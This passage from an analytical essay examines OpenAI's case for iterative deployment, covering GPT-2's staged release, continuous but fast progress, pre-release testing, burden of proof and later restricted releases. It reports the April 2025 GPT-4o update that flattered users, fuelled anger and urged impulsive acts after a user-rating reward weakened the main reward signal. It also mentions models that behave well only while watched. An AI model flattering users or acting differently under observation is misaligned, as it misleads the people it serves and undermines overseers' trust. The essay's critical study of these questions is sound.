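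OpenAI's 2025 statement that "we used to view" AGI as a discontinuous moment is also some evidence for its account, because it was describing its own past beliefs, which its leaders may have discussed in private. But OpenAI could have held that belief without basing its GPT-2 decision on it. To support its claim about GPT-2, OpenAI would need a document from the time, or an account from someone who took part, that connects the belief to the decision, and the 2025 post contains neither.

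Nolan thought OpenAI was blaming many of its safety and policy staff for assuming that AGI would emerge suddenly, but OpenAI wrote only "we". If it meant the policy staff, GPT-2 was a poor example, because Brundage was one of them and had said the opposite on the day of the release.

"None of it" is therefore a fair answer to the question Brundage asked, at least on the public evidence, but it would be wrong if the question were whether AGI influenced the release at all. Preparing for AGI was part of the reason OpenAI handled GPT-2 as it did, as Clark and Brockman both said.

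### Staged release and iterative deployment

Brundage claimed that the GPT-2 release foreshadowed OpenAI's current practice of iterative deployment and was "100% consistent" with it. The first claim is easier to defend. From May 2019 OpenAI released the model in steps, looked for effects after each one and published what it learned. The full model was about twelve times the size of the smallest. OpenAI released two sizes in between, so each model was only two to three times the size of the last. In 2026 Altman also traced iterative deployment back to GPT-2.

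The GPT-2 release does not seem fully consistent with iterative deployment, which is meant to make the next system safer. OpenAI had already built the full GPT-2 when it published the smallest version. Lessons from the smaller models could affect when it released the largest and how well other people were prepared, for example through better detectors, but OpenAI did not use those lessons to build a safer full model. The staged release was mainly a way to decide whether to publish the full model.

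OpenAI also had much less control over GPT-2 than it has over a service like ChatGPT, which runs on its own computers. There it can observe how people use the model, add safeguards, ban accounts or withdraw the model. Shevlane counts this ability to observe and adjust as one advantage of an API, which lets outside programs send requests to a model that stays with its developer. Because GPT-2's weights were published, OpenAI had to look for misuse on public forums and could do little about what it found. If the 774M model had proved harmful, OpenAI could have withheld the full one, but the 774M model would have remained in circulation.

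Mowshowitz overlooks this when he writes that OpenAI tested GPT-2 "while still being able to turn the damn thing off". OpenAI could turn off only the versions it had not yet published. His distinction between open and closed iterative deployment fits the case better. He thinks developers can responsibly move much faster with closed deployment, because they have better options if something goes wrong. By the same reasoning, developers who publish weights, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, should move more slowly.

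The 2025 post does not discuss staged release as a method, as Nolan noted. Robert Trager, the Oxford researcher, told her that OpenAI seemed to be preparing justifications for future actions that might not meet its past safety standards, and that it had not shown the new standards to be better. OpenAI's advice on published weights has hardly changed, though. OpenAI still tells developers to consider, before sharing a model widely, how a malicious person could modify it, including by fine-tuning. OpenAI and its partners did this with GPT-2 in 2019, when they fine-tuned it to write product reviews and extremist propaganda.

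## Does gradual progress make it safe to learn by releasing models?

Gradual progress helps make it safe to learn by releasing models, but it isn't enough. OpenAI's argument for release also requires that lessons from one system carry over to the next, and that failures show up while someone can still correct them. Even smooth progress can be too fast for either condition to hold.

OpenAI stated only the premise about continuity outright. Its caveat about lessons carrying over didn't specify how far they must carry over for release to be worth the risk, and OpenAI assumed that failures would appear early. A developer learns from a release only about harms that somebody notices, and avoids serious damage in the process only if those harms are small or reversible. Silly advice from a chatbot meets both conditions, but help with making a pathogen may not, because the first sign of trouble could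 be an outbreak.

### Continuous but fast

Forecasters usually call progress continuous when it follows the trend in past data. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* defines a discontinuity as an advance well above that trend, and measures its size by how many years the same gain would have taken at the old pace. Chess programs made a jump of a little over five years in 2007. AI Impacts found that jumps of more than about ten years are rare in technology. It had seen no convincing argument that AGI would be an exception, though it considered the question open. OpenAI's forecast is quite defensible in this sense.

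But the definition leaves out speed. A quantity that doubles every month is continuous if it has always doubled every month. AI Impacts also discusses AI that helps to build better AI. Each step would be only slightly faster than the last, so there would strictly be no discontinuity, but rapid enough growth would be "much like a discontinuity from our perspective". (AI Impacts doubted that this would happen, because feedback loops are common and seldom run that far.)

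MIRI's response to OpenAI suggests that the company may have been using "continuous" to mean slow and gradual. That would conflict with OpenAI's forecast that the world after AGI will differ more from today's than today's does from that of the 1500s. The response calls the forecast reasonable but argues that change on this scale would require AI that improves itself, so it would also be odd for "continuous" to mean "on the existing trend". The objection slightly overstates OpenAI's prediction, since the company expected the transformation to start within a few years and gave no date for its completion. Still, a developer that relies on learning many small lessons over time needs a reason to expect enough time to learn them, and OpenAI gave none. In November 2025 OpenAI itself described a very fast trend in which AI had gone, in just a few years, from software tasks that take a person a few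 seconds to tasks that take more than an hour.

Even when capability grows smoothly, releases can be too far apart to reveal a danger before users encounter it. As an invented example, suppose a single score measures capability, starting at 1 and doubling every four months. Models become dangerous at a score of 10, and a developer releases its newest model every eight months. The models released at months 0, 8 and 16 then score 1, 4 and 16. The developer's newest model reaches 10 after about 13.3 months, while users go straight from a model that scores 4 to one that scores 16. A forecaster could have predicted the score of 16 well in advance, but nobody could learn from using the month-8 model what happens at 10, or even that 10 was the threshold.

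More frequent releases would help. With monthly releases, each model is about 19% more capable than the last, and the models on either side of the threshold score 9.5 and 11.3. Trager told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases models very often and changes little each time. He thought this might not be practical for OpenAI, because some of its systems could differ greatly from their predecessors.

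Even with monthly releases, the developer's understanding lags if harm takes time to surface. If the developer needs three months to find out how people misuse a model, then at month 14 it understands only the models released up to month 11, the last of which scored 6.7. The safety of this approach therefore depends on how much capability grows in the time it takes to learn and apply a lesson, which can be a lot even when progress is continuous.

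The example also assumes that a safeguard works as well above the threshold as below it, but Mowshowitz expected otherwise. He thought there could be important "phase changes" between models, after which existing precautions would stop working or no longer match the threat. He also thought safeguards would probably fail at about the time failures became much more dangerous, since greater capability could cause both. He supported iterative deployment for the models of early 2025, with proper precautions, but only if developers used it partly "to figure out when to stop". He argued that a developer that waits for visible harm before responding to exponential growth will respond too late.

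### Testing before release

OpenAI's post responds to these objections with early work on risks, tests in secure settings and, if necessary, access for trusted users only. Secure testing helps most in the example, because the developer has the dangerous model in its laboratory for nearly three months before the month-16 release, and a test for the right danger would detect the problem then.

But the developer has to know which danger to test for. If real use reveals things that laboratory work misses, as OpenAI argues, then laboratory work will also miss some reasons not to release a model. The two positions are compatible if developers can foresee the severe dangers, such as help with cyberattacks, and miss only the milder ones. That may be true of most models so far, but gradual progress doesn't guarantee it. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks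 from AI, told Nolan that gradual rollouts might expose the world to harmful capabilities before developers had fully dealt with them.

Limiting a model to trusted users reduces that exposure, but the developer also learns less. A carefully chosen group of companies will not try everything a fraudster would, so good results from them provide little evidence about misuse after a general release.

Secure testing also has risks. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with the models' abilities. It had tightened the isolation of its research systems after a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, and it acknowledged that its monitoring had not covered every training run in which models used tools. Public release is still no better a place to discover a severe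 danger, but a developer may need strong safeguards before it trains or tests a model, well before it decides about release.

### Who has to produce the evidence?

Brundage's main worry was about who has the burden of proof, those who call a release safe or those who call it dangerous. He wrote on X that the section about GPT-2 seemed to treat concerns as alarmist and to require "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" before anyone acted on them. Without such evidence, the attitude seemed to be "just keep shipping". He called this a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI.

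The MIRI author made a related complaint about superintelligence. The author argued that if a company says it is building something far more intelligent than humanity, doesn't know how to control it and thinks it could cause human extinction, the company must show that it won't. OpenAI instead relied on the unproven hope that AI would help to solve alignment, and passed over well-known arguments that things could go wrong. The MIRI author's demand for proof before anyone builds superintelligence goes much further than Brundage's concern with how much evidence it takes to delay a release.

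OpenAI's text contradicts Brundage's reading, taken literally, that the company demands overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before it acts. OpenAI wrote, "The best time to act is before risks fully materialize," and promised to work on safeguards even for risks that were not yet causing harm and were far from deployment. It also said it would look for ways to study dangerous behaviour that nobody had yet seen in the real world.

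But a developer can keep these promises to prepare for risks while it continues to release models. OpenAI's caveat about unacceptable risks does cover withholding a model, but the company didn't say how strong the evidence of such risks would have to be, or what should happen when the evidence was unclear, as it had been with GPT-2. Together with the claim that deployment aids safety, this omission makes release the default, and people who doubt that a model is safe have to argue for an exception. Brundage was right about that default but exaggerated the evidence needed to overturn it. He was also discussing only one section, and the promises of early action come later in the document.

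### The flattering GPT-4o update

Seven weeks later, an OpenAI update tested both the method and the default. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT users a new version of GPT-4o, then the service's main model, that turned out to be markedly sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that, as well as flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

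The fault probably came from several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. So what the company learned from deployment helped to cause the problem.

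OpenAI's checks before release mostly looked good. The standard evaluations showed no cause for concern, and in an A/B test, which compares two versions on live users, the small group that tried the update seemed to like it. None of the checks tested specifically for sycophancy, even though staff had discussed the risk for some time. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out to Fortune (2025) that the company's Model Spec had a section against it.

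Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but the numbers were favourable and the company launched the update. It later called this "the wrong call". The release went ahead because the people with doubts couldn't produce measurements, which makes it a small example of the default that worried Brundage.

OpenAI responded quickly after the launch. By Sunday 27 April the model was clearly misbehaving. That night the company changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The reversal was complete about five days after the rollout began. OpenAI could withdraw the model because it had kept the weights private, whereas it had published GPT-2's.

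The episode fits the 2025 argument fairly well. Wide use exposed a fault that formal tests had missed, and OpenAI reversed it within days. In response, the company added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, relying on expert judgment even when the measurements looked good. This promise moved some of the burden of proof onto those who wanted to release.

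The problem was also easy to notice, because users could see that the model was flattering them, and many complained. If a model gave subtly bad medical advice, or behaved well only while it was being watched, the problem might have gone unnoticed for months. The case also complicates Trager's advice about small changes, because OpenAI had expected the update to be fairly subtle. It concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". Some testers had sensed the problem before the release, so OpenAI might have found it without exposing hundreds of millions of people if it had listened to them or tested for longer.

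### Later statements and restricted releases

OpenAI's November 2025 statement modified the argument. The company still wanted to study safety empirically, but now said this research could help decide whether the whole field should slow down as systems approached the ability to improve themselves. It called the risks of superintelligence "potentially catastrophic" and said that nobody should deploy such systems without being able to "robustly align and control them". OpenAI also described two possible futures. In one, AI spreads like earlier technologies and society has time to adapt. In the other, it develops faster than anything humanity has seen, and ordinary regulation may not be enough. The March post had listed time to adapt as a benefit of iterative deployment, but in the second future, releasing models step by step might not give society enough time.

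Altman's principles of April 2026 stay closer to the original. He described iterative deployment as one of the most important things OpenAI had worked out, and he thought society as a whole should also adjust to each new level of capability in turn. But he did not mean it to be the company's only safety strategy. He expected periods when OpenAI would have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious problems before going further. He also wrote that OpenAI should be cautious when uncertain and relax its restrictions as evidence accumulates, which is nearly the reverse of the rule Brundage had feared. However, Altman offered this as a guide to how much freedom users should have, not as a test that every new model must pass.

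That month Anthropic, a rival developer, had gone further by withholding an actual model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release. It gave the large increase in capabilities as its reason, and reported a "striking leap" in test scores over its previous best model. A leap over the last model is not necessarily a leap above the trend, so this doesn't refute the continuous view. The model had found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities. Through *Project Glasswing*, Anthropic gave access to partners such as Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that defenders would have a head start. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, agreed with the restriction.

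Anthropic's decision fits the exception for trusted users in OpenAI's post, but departs from the post's presumption in favour of wide release. It also resembles OpenAI's handling of GPT-2, but Anthropic had much stronger evidence of danger than OpenAI had in 2019, because Mythos Preview had already demonstrated the dangerous ability.

OpenAI's restricted release of GPT-5.6 in June 2026 looks similar but was less voluntary. OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it was starting with a small group of trusted partners at the US government's request. Axios reported in *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) that about 20 companies took part, with the government's approval. OpenAI objected to making this the normal procedure because it kept the best tools from users and the people who defend computer systems. The government lifted the restrictions after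 testing, and OpenAI planned a general release for 9 July, two weeks after the preview began.

OpenAI also gave reasons of its own. The strongest version, Sol, had found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but had not produced a complete working attack by itself, so it fell short of "Critical", the level of hacking ability that OpenAI treats as most dangerous. But OpenAI thought such tests could not capture every way of using the model, and it cited this uncertainty and a "step change in capabilities" to explain the stronger safeguards and phased release. That is consistent with its 2025 promise to restrict access when necessary, though "step change" fits poorly with a forecast of steady progress. Because the government had asked for the limits, the episode is weak evidence of what OpenAI would have done alone.

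The events of August are better evidence. OpenAI had preliminary signs that its next model, Astra, might reach the Critical level. It paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, kept its largest planned run on hold, and began to require stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. This departs from learning by release, because the company wanted the evidence before it had a finished product. It also acted on far less than overwhelming evidence. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic said that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its latest report.

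The caution changed when and how OpenAI released the model more than whether it did. On 3 September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it did rate Critical, with stronger protections against harmful hacking (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). Selected organisations got it first, and paying customers were to follow within days. OpenAI reserved the strongest hacking abilities for trusted testers.

Altman and Brockman's proposal of 30 November 2026 is the clearest departure from the March 2025 argument. It would require safeguards before each capability threshold, putting the burden of proof on developers who want to go further. Constantin reported that where the first threshold is set should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Stephen Downes, who writes about online learning, dismissed the plan as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. He has a point, since the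 limits could keep rising. But even rising limits would slow a developer down if it had to offer proof each time and someone else judged that proof.

The two men still picture progress as a curve on which developers can mark thresholds. They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, as Leahy had done when he compared his model with GPT-2. In the example with invented numbers, everyone could use such a score to see when a model had reached 10, but they would need some other way to find out, preferably before month 13, that the danger began at 10.
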